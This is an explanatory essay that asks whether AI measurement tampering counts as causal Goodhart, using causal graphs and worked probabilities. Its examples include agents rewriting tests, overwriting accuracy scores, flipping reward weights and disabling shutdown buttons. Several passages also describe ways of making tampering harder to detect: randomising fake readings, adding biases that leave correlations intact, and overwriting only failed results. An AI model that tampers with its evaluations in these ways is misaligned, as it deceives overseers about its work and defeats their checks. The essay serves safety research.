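# Is measurement tampering a case of causal Goodhart?

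## What are Goodhart's law, causal graphs and measurement tampering?

Measurement tampering is when an AI system interferes with the sensors, tests or rewards that people use to judge its work. For example, a coding model tampers with a measurement if it rewrites its tests so that they pass but leaves the program broken. Goodhart's law is an older idea from economics that a statistic tends to become less reliable once people use it to guide decisions. According to one argument, a causal graph (a diagram of what influences what) shows that tampering is only an extreme case of Goodhart's law.

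### Goodhart's law and its four types

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the bank had picked. That year the British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, lists one of his papers there as the first reference to the law. In his short history of the phrase, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes it as a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Many people know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's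 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the law concerns real relationships, which hold only under the institutions of the time. Once a bank acts on a statistic, the firms and people under its control have a reason to change their behaviour to hit the target. Goodhart adds that the authorities also like to show that they have met their targets, and may let manipulation pass when they notice it.

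To apply the law outside banking, we need two general terms. The goal, G, is what somebody wants: low inflation, pupils who can read, working code. The measure or proxy, M, is what they observe and optimise instead, such as a money total, an exam mark or the number of tests passed. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, treat both as functions that assign a number to each possible state of the world, s. G(s) is how good the state really is, and M(s) is how good it looks. Because the person in charge cannot act on G(s) directly, they settle for states in which M(s) is at or above some threshold. This works as long as M(s) and G(s) move together. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes that statistical relationship collapse.

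Garrabrant had earlier sorted these collapses into four types in an essay called *Goodhart Taxonomy*, with examples from basketball. Height correlates with basketball ability, so a scout whose goal is ability might use height as the measure. In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest values of the measure also means choosing cases where it overstates the goal. A random seven-footer is probably a worse player than a six-foot-three star. In extremal Goodhart, very high values of the measure occur in unusual circumstances where the usual relationship between measure and goal fails. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

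The example for causal Goodhart swaps the roles, so height is the goal and basketball skill is the measure. Someone who wants to be taller notices that tall people play basketball well, and takes up basketball. Their skill improves but they don't grow taller, because skill at basketball doesn't cause height. In adversarial Goodhart, other people know which measure is in use and manipulate it for their own aims, as when aspiring professional players lie about their height. Garrabrant considers this last type the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original observation.

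### Seeing a high reading and making one

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The smallest useful graph has one arrow:

room temperature → thermometer reading

Someone who wants a warm room might check a thermometer. The room's temperature is the goal (G) and the thermometer reading is the measure (M). The temperature causes the reading, so the causal graph is G → M.

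An argument in *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) shows why the arrow runs from the room's temperature to the thermometer's reading. While the thermometer hangs in the air, either could be used to predict the other. In cold water, however, the thermometer gives a low reading whether the room is warm or cold. The room's temperature and the water together determine the reading, but the reading doesn't determine the room's temperature, even together with the water.

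There are two ways to come by a high reading. One is to walk in and see it, and the other is to warm the bulb with a lighter. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that the room is warm on half of all days, and that the thermometer reads high on nine warm days in ten and on one cold day in ten. High readings then turn up on half of all days, and nine in ten of those days are warm. A visitor who sees a high reading should be 90 per cent confident that the room is warm. A visitor who produces the high reading with a lighter has learnt nothing about the room, and should stay at 50 per cent:

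P(G = warm | M = high) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9

P(G = warm | do(M = high)) = 0.5

The upright bar means "given". The *do* in the second line is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. do(M = m) means that somebody sets M to the value m from outside, so its usual causes no longer determine it. On the graph, this deletes the arrows into M. Without an intervention, the probability of any combination of room and reading is P(G) × P(M | G). The intervention removes the second factor, because the reading no longer depends on the room, and leaves P(G), the ordinary chance of a warm day.

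Pearl's example in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* is a garden sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Seeing the sprinkler on is evidence that the season is dry, but turning it on by hand gives no evidence about the season. Statistics alone cannot establish the effect of such an intervention. For example, a complete table of how often each thermometer reading occurs with each temperature would not show what happens when someone holds a lighter to the thermometer, because the table would be the same whether the temperature caused the reading or the reading caused the temperature.

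Intervening on the goal has a different effect. Turning on the heating amounts to do(G = warm), which cuts no arrow into M, so the thermometer responds as it would on any warm day, with a 90 per cent chance of a high reading. Heating only the thermometer, by contrast, leaves the room as it was. Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart relies on this asymmetry. The failure occurs when one makes the measure high, but not when one only searches for cases where it is already high.

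Deleting an arrow is legitimate only if the intervention overrides the usual causes of one variable and does not interfere with the processes that govern the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) includes this condition in its definition of an intervention. Real acts meet it to varying degrees. Rischel and Weichwald's *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) also uses a room thermometer, and lists three acts that do(T = t), where T is the reading, might describe: lighting a lighter next to the thermometer, taping its needle in place, or swapping it for a digital one that shows no decimals. The taped needle fits the formula best, since it shows the same value whatever the air temperature is. The digital thermometer fits worst because its reading, though rounded, still depends on the room's temperature.

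### Tampering, and what is not tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result instead of achieving one. More generally, it means changing a measurement, or the process that produces it, so that the measurement looks good even though the goal is not met. The designer has the goal and chooses the measure used to score the agent's actions.

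One of the short Python programs that Roger and colleagues built as test material contains an altered sensor. The program starts with a diamond in a "vault", which is a list. Some lines of code then act as a protector and others as a robber. Afterwards, three checks test how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and whether the printed description of the vault mentions a diamond. The protector's lines replace the shininess check with a function that always returns 5, the correct value for a diamond, and also falsify the printed description. The robber's lines remove the diamond. The hardness check is unaltered, but the vault now contains a rock as hard as a diamond, so all three checks pass even though the diamond is gone.

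In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) study systems that rewrite the software around a language model, including the parts that run and score the model. They give a cruder example of overwriting, in which two lines in a batch of mostly harmless edits replace the overall accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. Their criteria for tampering compare the code before and after the edit and don't consider intent. Roger and colleagues' word "illusion" more strongly suggests intent.

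Reward tampering is measurement tampering in which the measure is a reward, the number that a reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to maximise. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a reward is the output of a process, which may be called the agent's evaluator. This process typically includes a program that computes the reward (the reward function), a way to give that program information about the world, and perhaps a way for users to correct it. An agent might interfere with any of these parts. The researchers use causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent would gain by doing so. These diagrams are causal graphs with added nodes for the agent's decisions and for what it maximises.

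Their example of an altered reward function is a small grid game in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds, so each diamond should earn +1 and each rock −1. But these two weights are stored on tiles in the grid, and the agent can flip a weight's sign by stepping on its tile. An agent that maximises reward will set both weights to +1 and then deliver everything it can find. Delivering one diamond and two rocks then earns 3 points, while the intended weights would give 1 − 2 = −1.

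Human feedback is a third target. Everitt and colleagues cite the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". If that is true, and the designers wanted to serve useful content, the likes partly reflect the algorithm's effect on the user and are a correspondingly weaker measure of how useful the content is.

An agent can also earn a high score without doing what people wanted, even when the score is measured correctly. The usual example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learnt to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the points would reflect progress in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle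 and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The game counted the hits correctly, and the mistake was to reward them when people wanted the boat to finish the race.

This is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Writers differ on whether it includes tampering. Roger and colleagues call measurement tampering a type of specification gaming, and Krakovna and colleagues list reward tampering among the problems that a solution to specification gaming must overcome. Everitt and colleagues exclude the gaming of a reward function from reward tampering, although Everitt, Krakovna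 and Ramana Kumar worked on both that publication and *Specification gaming*. The narrower usage is more helpful for asking what tampering is, because it separates a badly chosen measure from one that somebody has interfered with.

Even so, some cases are borderline. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learnt to hover between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. They classify this as specification gaming, yet the hand's position corrupted the information the evaluator relied on, much as the hard rock did in the vault. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour. They separate agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment, but acknowledge that their categories overlap somewhat.

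The clearest cases of tampering look much like the taped needle. Replacing an accuracy score with 1.0 is do(M = 1.0), which changes the number without making the model better at its task. Manheim and Garrabrant include a subtype of causal Goodhart, metric manipulation, for setting the measure directly. In the original essay, Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, and if the resemblance holds, tampering would provide many. But a person who tapes a thermometer's needle is not usually graded by the thermometer, whereas a model that rewrites its own tests is graded by those tests and may have rewritten them for that reason. Is measurement tampering one of the four types or something else?

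## How does the argument make tampering a case of causal Goodhart?

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The measure M carries information about the goal G because G causes M.
2. An agent that tampers raises M by a route that does not pass through G.
3. Causal Goodhart is what happens when someone raises M by a route that does not pass through G.
4. So tampering is a case of causal Goodhart.

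In the vault program, the altered shininess check passes whether or not there is a diamond, so M can be high when G is not. The conclusion that tampering is a case of causal Goodhart follows from the premises.

The reduction is the stronger claim that tampering is *nothing more* than a case of causal Goodhart. The premises don't establish this, since tampering could be a case of causal Goodhart and still involve more than that, just as arson involves more than burning.

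The third premise comes from Garrabrant's abstract model in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which also allows for a third thing causing both G and M. The model covers any variable that correlates with a goal, without reference to sensors, rewards or motives.

Garrabrant's examples are about people. One is eating caviar to become rich. Another, offered tentatively, is a patient who avoids the doctor because people who hear no bad news about their health are usually healthy. He had no good AI example because he thought that most AI systems did not act in environments where causal Goodhart would be a problem, and that the rest could easily avoid the error. But he was thinking of mistakes, and a tampering agent need not be making one. A reader's comment under Manheim's essay *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* gives an AI example. People want an AI to make them happier and measure their happiness with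 an online questionnaire, and the AI plans to hack it.

### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant split causal Goodhart into three subtypes, according to where on the graph somebody intervenes.

In a shared-cause intervention, some variable X causes both the goal and the measure, and somebody changes X:

G ← X → M

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher whose pupils take two tests with correlated results. One test is the goal and the other is the measure. The teacher trains general test-taking skills, which improves results on both, but the pupils now differ less in those skills, so a pupil's mark on one test predicts their mark on the other less well. Suppose that skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in each mark. The correlation between the tests is then 0.5, and it drops to zero if the teacher brings every pupil to the same skill level. Manheim and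 Garrabrant point out that the overall result may still be better. This makes the subtype a poor model of tampering, which raises the measure without a matching improvement in the goal.

In an intermediary intervention, X lies on the path from the goal to the measure:

G → X → M

Whoever sets X controls M, and G no longer affects M. For example, someone could hold a photograph of a diamond in front of a vault's camera. The camera still works perfectly, but the light reaching its lens no longer depends on what is in the vault. Everitt and colleagues have a category for this kind of tampering, in which the agent leaves the reward function alone and influences the function's input.

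The third subtype is metric manipulation, where somebody sets M and changes nothing else. The example is a teacher who alters grades, which adds nothing to what the pupils have learnt. If the teacher alters only some of the grades, the whole set becomes less useful but not useless. A footnote restricts the example to a teacher whose own goal is at stake, and a teacher who is meant to serve somebody else's goal would come under adversarial Goodhart.

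The line between an intermediary intervention and metric manipulation depends on which variable one calls M. The essay *Defining AI wireheading* imagines a weather-controlling AI that earns reward for increasing air pressure. (Wireheading is an older name for an agent's taking control of its own reward signal.) The reward depends on the pressure through a chain:

air pressure → air around the barometer → barometer reading → signal on the wire → reward counter

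The AI could build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air, set the barometers to record high pressure, alter the signal on the wire, or rewrite the counter. The essay classes all four as clear wireheading. If M is the reward counter, rewriting the counter is metric manipulation and the other three are intermediary interventions. If M is the barometer reading, rewriting the counter doesn't affect M. So it makes sense to define M as the number the agent finally receives. Then all four acts raise M by changing something that comes after the air pressure in the causal chain, as the argument requires.

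The essay treats it as a less clear case when an AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide to raise the pressure. The graph shows that this is not tampering, because the extra gas raises the real air pressure and the barometers respond correctly. The designers' mistake was to ask for high pressure.

### What does the agent change?

Krakovna and Kumar equated tampering with causal Goodhart in 2019. They were trying to match Garrabrant's four types of Goodhart effect to a classification that sorts AI safety problems by the stage at which the agent's objective departs from what the designer wanted. A designer starts with wishes, chooses a formalism to express them, writes down an objective such as a reward function, and implements it in code. They matched regressional Goodhart to what the designer loses by choosing a formalism. They matched extremal Goodhart to errors in the written objective,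 including those that allow specification gaming. They matched causal Goodhart to tampering, which exploits flaws in the implementation, such as a bug that lets the agent overwrite its reward.

Their causal graph for tampering has one more variable than the thermometer's:

G → M ← W

W is anything that affects the measure without going through the goal, and tampering occurs when the agent intervenes on W. Manheim and Garrabrant had already described an agent that raises the measure by finding and changing an extra cause of it that the designer overlooked or assumed to be constant. They discuss this under adversarial Goodhart but note that it is a form of causal Goodhart.

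Krakovna and Kumar suggest four candidates for W. One is the set of weights in a reward function, as in the game with rocks and diamonds. The reward there is

M = (diamond weight × diamonds delivered) + (rock weight × rocks delivered)

and G is the number of diamonds delivered. Once the agent has flipped the rock weight to +1, each rock it delivers raises M but not G. This fits the graph, although each diamond still adds a point, so the agent has altered how the reading depends on the goal without fixing the reading itself.

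Another candidate is the set of parameters that determine what the agent's sensors show in each state of the world. A camera's angle would be a simple example, and it also fits the graph.

The third is human feedback, and whether it fits depends on how the designers use it. If people rate each piece of work and the rating is the reward, the rating lies on the path from G to M, and an agent that flatters the raters is making an intermediary intervention. If the ratings instead train a reward function that scores later work, they are a separate influence on the later scores, as W should be.

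The last candidate is the status of a shutdown button, which fits badly because a shutdown button doesn't measure anything. An agent that disables the button can earn more reward by continuing to work. If it earns that reward by delivering more diamonds, the causal path is W → G → M, which runs through the goal, so the case is neither causal Goodhart nor measurement tampering. One could object that a designer who presses the button wants the agent to stop, so nothing the agent does afterwards can serve the designer's goal. On that reading, M rises without G and the case is causal Goodhart. It is still not measurement tampering, because the sensors, the weights and the diamond count are as the designer left them.

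Everitt and colleagues describe a narrower overlap, in which an agent tampers with its reward by preventing users from updating its reward function. By that standard, a button belongs on the list only if pressing it would change how the evaluator scores the agent.

The mapping has a more serious difficulty with specification gaming, which Krakovna and Kumar file under extremal Goodhart. They argue that following the track in the boat race is only a local maximum of the reward, meaning that small changes to it lower the score, while circling the lagoon is the overall maximum and lies outside the range of behaviour that the designers had in mind. That is a fair description. But the boat also fits their graph for tampering:

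progress in the race → points ← circling the lagoon

The boat raised its points by means other than progress in the race, which is all that Garrabrant's model requires. It differs from the agent that flips a weight because the game still computed the boat's reward as its designers had written it. Krakovna and Kumar's classification captures this difference by distinguishing a written objective from its implementation, but the graph leaves it out. So if the argument shows that tampering is causal Goodhart, it also shows that much ordinary gaming is.

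### In what sense is tampering extreme?

A worked example helps to show what "extreme" can mean. Suppose that G varies from case to case along a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. The measure is G plus some noise, which is independent of G and has mean 0 and variance 0.25. M then has a variance of 1.25, of which G contributes 1/1.25, or 80 per cent. The best prediction of G from an honest reading is therefore 0.8 times the reading. Writing E for the average value,

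E(G | M = 3) = 0.8 × 3 = 2.4

E(G | do(M = 3)) = 0

The difference between 3 and 2.4 is regressional Goodhart, since a reading as high as 3 is usually partly due to lucky noise. *Robust Delegation*, an essay by Abram Demski and Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that an estimate that allows for the noise, as 2.4 does, removes this predictable shortfall. The further drop from 2.4 to 0 is causal Goodhart. No adjustment to the reading can correct for it, because a reading that somebody has set contains no information about G.

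Tampering can therefore remove the correlation between goal and measure entirely. In this example, the correlation is 0.89 before anyone interferes and zero if an agent sets every reading without regard to G.

An agent that forges only a few readings can greatly lower the average value of G among the highest readings while leaving most of the overall correlation in place. Honest readings of 3 or more occur in about four cases in a thousand, and the average value of G in those cases is about 2.7. If the agent picks one case in a hundred at random and sets its reading to 3, forgeries outnumber honest readings by nearly three to one among readings of 3 or more, and the average value of G there falls to about 0.7. The correlation across all cases falls only from 0.89 to 0.86, so someone who checked the measure by its overall correlation with the goal would notice very little.

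Tampering can also be extreme because the goal doesn't limit how high the measure can go. An honest reading of 10 would practically never occur, and if it did, the best guess for G would be 8. An agent that can write to M may be able to produce 10 as easily as 3, and the average value of G is 0 either way. Milder kinds of causal Goodhart usually have limits; for example, practising basketball improves a short person's game only so far. The scale may still have a maximum, such as 1.0 for an accuracy score, but with tampering a broken model can reach it as easily as a good one.

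In extremal Goodhart, "extremal" means that the usual relationship between measure and goal fails at unusual values, which is different from both of these. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than those it was designed for, even though nobody has touched it. This cannot happen in the worked example, because G and M have the same relationship at every value. A forged reading also doesn't have to be unusual. The false shininess reading in the vault was the normal one for a diamond, and in the worked example, setting M to a modest 1 makes the prediction for G wrong by 0.8.

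### Who keeps tampering separate?

Several AI safety researchers put tampering and Goodhart's law under different headings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, appeared two years before Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. It lists Goodhart's law as one of six sources of reward hacking, a broad term for getting high reward in ways the designer did not intend. In its example, a designer notices that an office-cleaning robot normally uses bleach in proportion to how much it cleans, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot might then pour the bleach down the drain.

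Tampering appears under another heading, "environmental embedding". Some physical thing, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, and an agent that can reach it can give itself a high score. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a game-playing agent that tampers with the sensor that counts its points. They say that feedback loops, a further source on the list, can be considered a special case of Goodhart's law, but they don't say this of environmental embedding.

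The text does separate the two, then, but its example of Goodhart's law has the same graph as tampering:

cleaning → bleach used ← pouring bleach away

The robot's heavy use of bleach is causal Goodhart by Garrabrant's definition, and so is interfering with the points sensor. The reduction is right that the two cases have something in common, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* separates them because of a difference that the graph leaves out. The robot really does use a lot of bleach, whereas the agent that reaches the sensor has physically replaced the mechanism meant to evaluate it. The researchers expected this form of reward hacking to be particularly difficult to prevent.

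Everitt and colleagues distinguish reward tampering from gaming, but this is compatible with the reduction because both could be kinds of causal Goodhart. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues, makes the same distinction on practical grounds, because a better reward function would in principle solve gaming, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the reward function.

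Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the distinction "somewhat imprecise". They argue that if the state of the world that the reward function scores includes the effects of tampering, the function could prohibit every form of it, and failing to do so would be another mistake in the reward function. This is true in principle, but a penalty for tampering only works while the program that applies it is intact. For example, code that replaces the final score with 1.0 also removes the penalty.

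MIRI's essay leaves the question open. Demski and Garrabrant go through the four types of Goodhart's law, then describe agents that take control of whatever their designers have marked as the source of value. They don't decide whether this is one of the four types, a fifth, or something else. Garrabrant devised the four types, so his hesitation carries some weight.

Their examples suggest a reason for it. An agent that seizes its reward button fits the reduction easily. But they also consider an agent that tries to satisfy human preferences by giving people a drug that makes them want only more of the drug. That agent has changed G itself, and the reduction assumes that tampering leaves G alone.

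Other writers put tampering under adversarial Goodhart, because the agent has aims of its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao and colleagues, classifies active manipulation of the proxy as adversarial Goodhart. Its example of causal Goodhart involves no manipulation. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model learns to favour length, and optimising against it produces longer answers that are no better. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* tentatively defines wireheading as adversarial Goodhart in which deceiving the person in charge is easier than achieving their goal.

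More recent work is still divided, largely because some definitions start from the gap between measure and goal and others from what the agent interferes with. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use both approaches. They define a "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward, and treat tampering with an evaluator as one way to exploit it, alongside flattery and padding. But when they sort reward hacks by what the agent exploits, they put rewriting tests and tampering with rewards in a separate class. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses Goodhart's name only for agents that face a fixed evaluation system. An agent that makes the evaluation less effective, for example by producing work that is harder to assess, belongs to a separate "Campbell regime", named after Campbell's law, a related principle about the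 corruption of social statistics.

The broadest merger comes from the research group Convergence Analysis. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, attributes every Goodhart problem to a misunderstanding of how three variables affect one another: the intervention, the target and the measure. The intended order is

intervention → target → measure

On this account, a designer whose agent tampers has overlooked an arrow that runs directly from the intervention to the measure.

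## Does tampering cut the link between the measure and the goal?

The goal may still affect the measure even if the designer has overlooked something else that affects the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's model of metric manipulation rules this out, because in that model setting the measure breaks its relationship with the goal. A taped thermometer needle fits the model, but the game with rocks and diamonds does not, because each diamond still earns a point after the agent has tampered. So do(M = m) may describe only some kinds of tampering.

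### Two kinds of intervention

Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, distinguish structural interventions from parametric ones. A structural intervention takes complete control of a variable. If a coin flip decides who gets the drug in a trial, a patient's age has no influence on their treatment, and the arrow from age to treatment disappears from the causal graph.

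A parametric intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes but keeps the arrows from those causes in the causal graph. Eberhardt and Scheines give the example of paying people an extra $10,000 a year. A person's income still depends on their education and their parents' income, but it is $10,000 higher than it would have been.

They represent both kinds as a switch, I, with a single arrow into the variable it affects. While the switch is off, everything works as usual. If the variable is a measure M whose only cause is the goal G, turning the switch on has one of two effects:

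structural: P(M | G) becomes P(M | I = on)

parametric: P(M | G) becomes P(M | G, I = on)

The structural formula no longer contains G, but the parametric one does. Neither kind of intervention changes P(G), and in both cases the switch must have no causes.

Korb, Hope and colleagues (2004), in *Varieties of causal intervention*, call these two kinds of intervention "independent" and "dependent", and many later writers call them "hard" and "soft". *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives knocking out a gene as an example of a hard intervention and silencing it as an example of a soft one. But "soft" sometimes has a wider meaning. In *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), a soft intervention replaces the function that determines a variable with another function, which may be a constant. Whether tampering cuts the link therefore depends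 on whether the new function still depends on the goal.

Four kinds of tampering give four different functions. Leaving out the sensor's ordinary noise, they are:

- overwriting: M = c
- adding a bias: M = G + W
- changing the observation function: M = f(G; Θ)
- selective tampering: M = c if the goal has failed, and otherwise the honest reading

### Overwriting and adding a bias

An agent can overwrite a reading by editing a saved score, which changes one value, or by replacing the code that produces the readings, as the protector did with the shininess check in the vault program. In both cases, the goal has no effect on the new reading.

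Identical readings may make the designer suspicious, so a more careful agent could vary them. In the earlier example with normal distributions, the agent could draw each fake reading at random from the same distribution as the honest ones. The overall distribution would stay the same, but the readings would have no correlation with the goal. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) calls this a stochastic intervention and treats do(M = m) as the special case with only one possible value. Under either intervention, no variable in the original graph still causes the measure.

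If the agent instead adds a bias of 3 to every reading, the correlation stays at 0.89, because the differences between readings don't change. A designer who picks the ten cases with the highest readings will still pick the same ten. But if the designer accepts every case with a reading of at least 3, half of all cases now pass, and the average value of G among them falls from about 2.7 to about 0.7.

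This is a problem for the reduction if a Goodhart effect requires the correlation to collapse, because the agent has tampered with the measure and the correlation hasn't changed. One reply is that the designer's rule for predicting the goal has still failed. The rule was to multiply the reading by 0.8, and its predictions are now 2.4 too high in every case. The correlation also falls if the designer pools readings from before and after the tampering (to 0.53 with equal numbers of each). The reply works, but only if the "statistical relationship" in the definition of a Goodhart effect covers more than the correlation within one set of readings.

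A bias that varies from case to case does lower the correlation. If W is independent of the goal and has a variance of 4, the variance of the measure rises from 1.25 to 5.25, and the correlation is

1 / √5.25 = 0.44

The goal still affects the measure as it did before, but the bias now accounts for most of the variation in the readings. A designer who knew the size of the bias could correct for it by subtracting its average and multiplying what remains by 0.19 instead of 0.8. The estimates would be poor, but right on average. No such correction can recover information about the goal from readings the agent has made up.

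Statistically, an independent bias looks just like a noisier sensor, as in regressional Goodhart. Mateusz defines regressional Goodhart by a direct arrow from the intervention to the measure, in addition to the path through the goal, so some tampering fits that definition. By Garrabrant's test, however, adding a bias is causal Goodhart, because the agent has raised the measure.

### Changing what the sensor responds to

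Everitt and colleagues write a sensor's reading as a function of the state of the world and a parameter, Θ, which describes how the reading depends on whatever matters for the task. If the goal G is what matters, the reading is M = f(G; Θ). The agent tampers with the sensor when it moves Θ outside the range the designers intended.

They illustrate this with another version of the grid game. The agent and its reward function have a view of only four tiles at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the goal area in that view. The agent can add a fake diamond to the view by stepping on a special tile. The fakes stay in view as the agent moves around, so the researchers compare them to pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

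If the agent puts one picture on the lens, the reward still depends on the other three tiles. Once it has put up four, it sees four diamonds in the goal area regardless of what is there, so M = 4. Repeating the same act can thus take an agent from changing the observation function to overwriting.

A changed function can also preserve all the information in the measure. Consider a sensor that reads "good" or "bad" and is right 90 per cent of the time, and an agent that meets the goal on half of its tasks. A good reading normally means a 90 per cent chance of success. Eberhardt and Scheines mention an intervention that swaps the probabilities of a yes/no variable. After such a swap, the sensor reads "good" for one success in ten and nine failures in ten, so a good reading means only a 10 per cent chance of success. Anyone who knows about the swap can reverse the readings and be right as often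 as before. An agent that usually fails would gain from the swap, because it would get more good readings.

An agent might also make its failures harder to notice without touching the evaluator's code, as in the "Campbell regime" of *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Suppose the sensor then misses half of all failures instead of a tenth, but still passes 90 per cent of successes. The chance of success given a good reading is now 64 per cent (0.45 / 0.70). The link is weaker, but the goal still affects the reading.

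Whether tampering changes an arrow depends on which variables the modeller has drawn. If the graph is just G → M, taping a picture of a diamond to the lens changes the arrow, because M no longer responds to G as it did. If the graph is G → M ← Θ, both arrows stay the same and Θ takes a new value. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013) shows that one can always redraw the graph this way, since any change to the function that determines a variable can be drawn as an added cause of that variable. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent could instead hold the picture in front of the camera. The camera would still show whatever was in front of it, so its relationship to the full state of the world would stay the same, but its relationship to the diamonds would change. The probabilities of each reading when the goal is met and when it isn't are a better guide than the arrows,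 because they don't depend on how one draws the graph.

### Overwriting only the failures

An agent that can tell whether it has succeeded might overwrite the reading only when it has failed, because after a success the reading will probably be good without tampering. The table compares this policy with others, using the sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time and the goal that the agent meets half the time.

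| Readings the agent overwrites to "good" | Chance of "good" if the goal is met | Chance of "good" if it has failed | Chance the goal is met, given "good" | Chance the goal is met, given "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Half, at random | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | (no bad readings) |
| Only those where the goal has failed | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

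Out of 100 tasks in the last row, the agent succeeds at 50 and fails at 50. It overwrites the readings for all 50 failures with "good". It leaves the 50 successes to the sensor, which reads 45 of them as good and 5 as bad. Only 45 of the 95 good readings come from successes, so a good reading slightly lowers the probability that the agent has met the goal, from 50 to 47 per cent. All 5 bad readings come from successes, so a bad reading proves that the agent has met the goal.

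This could not happen if the agent had cut the link. Under do(M = good), the reading would be good whether or not the agent met the goal. Here failure makes a good reading certain, while success leaves a 10 per cent chance of a bad one. The goal now affects the measure by two routes:

G → M

G → agent's decision to overwrite → M

With selective tampering, the outcome still affects the reading, but through the agent's decision, and failure makes a good reading more likely than success does. Without tampering, the chance of a good reading is 90 per cent after success and 10 per cent after failure. Selective tampering raises the chance after failure to 100 per cent.

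The reversal depends on the sensor making mistakes. With a perfect sensor, successes and failures would all read "good", and the designer would learn nothing from the readings. The reversal also depends on the agent watching the goal rather than the sensor. If the agent watched the sensor and changed every bad reading to a good one, a good reading would mean a 50 per cent chance of success, just as if the agent had overwritten every reading.

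Agents can also misjudge their own work. Suppose the agent is right 80 per cent of the time about whether it has succeeded, its mistakes are unrelated to the sensor's, and it overwrites the reading whenever it thinks it has failed. The chance of success is then 53 per cent after a good reading and 31 per cent after a bad one. Success is again more likely after a good reading than after a bad one, but a good reading is almost worthless as evidence of success.

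Some evidence indicates that AI agents are selective in this way. *CheatBench* (2026), which compares how often nine AI agents cheat at various tasks, reports that they cheat less often after finding a clue. This suggests that cheating depends partly on how the honest work is going, although cheating is broader than measurement tampering.

A selective agent can even remove the correlation while leaving both routes in place. In the example with normal distributions, suppose that the agent can see G and adds 3 − G to the reading. Then

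M = G + (3 − G) + noise = 3 + noise

and the correlation between the goal and the measure is zero. Yet the sensor responds to the goal as it always did, and the agent responds by exactly the opposite amount. If the agent could add no more than 4, the readings would start to fall again in cases where G was below −1. Eberhardt and Scheines, like many researchers who infer causes from statistics, assume that no two causal paths cancel each other out. They call this assumption faithfulness. Exact cancellation would usually be a coincidence, but an agent that tops up every reading to the same target produces it routinely.

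Causality researchers have a notation for setting a variable by a rule. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) calls this a conditional intervention and writes it do{A = h(X)}, where A's value depends on X. *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes* (2026) says to draw such a change by deleting the arrows from the variable's old causes, then adding arrows from whatever the new rule depends on. For selective tampering, this means deleting the arrow from G to M and then redrawing it, because the new rule also depends on the goal.

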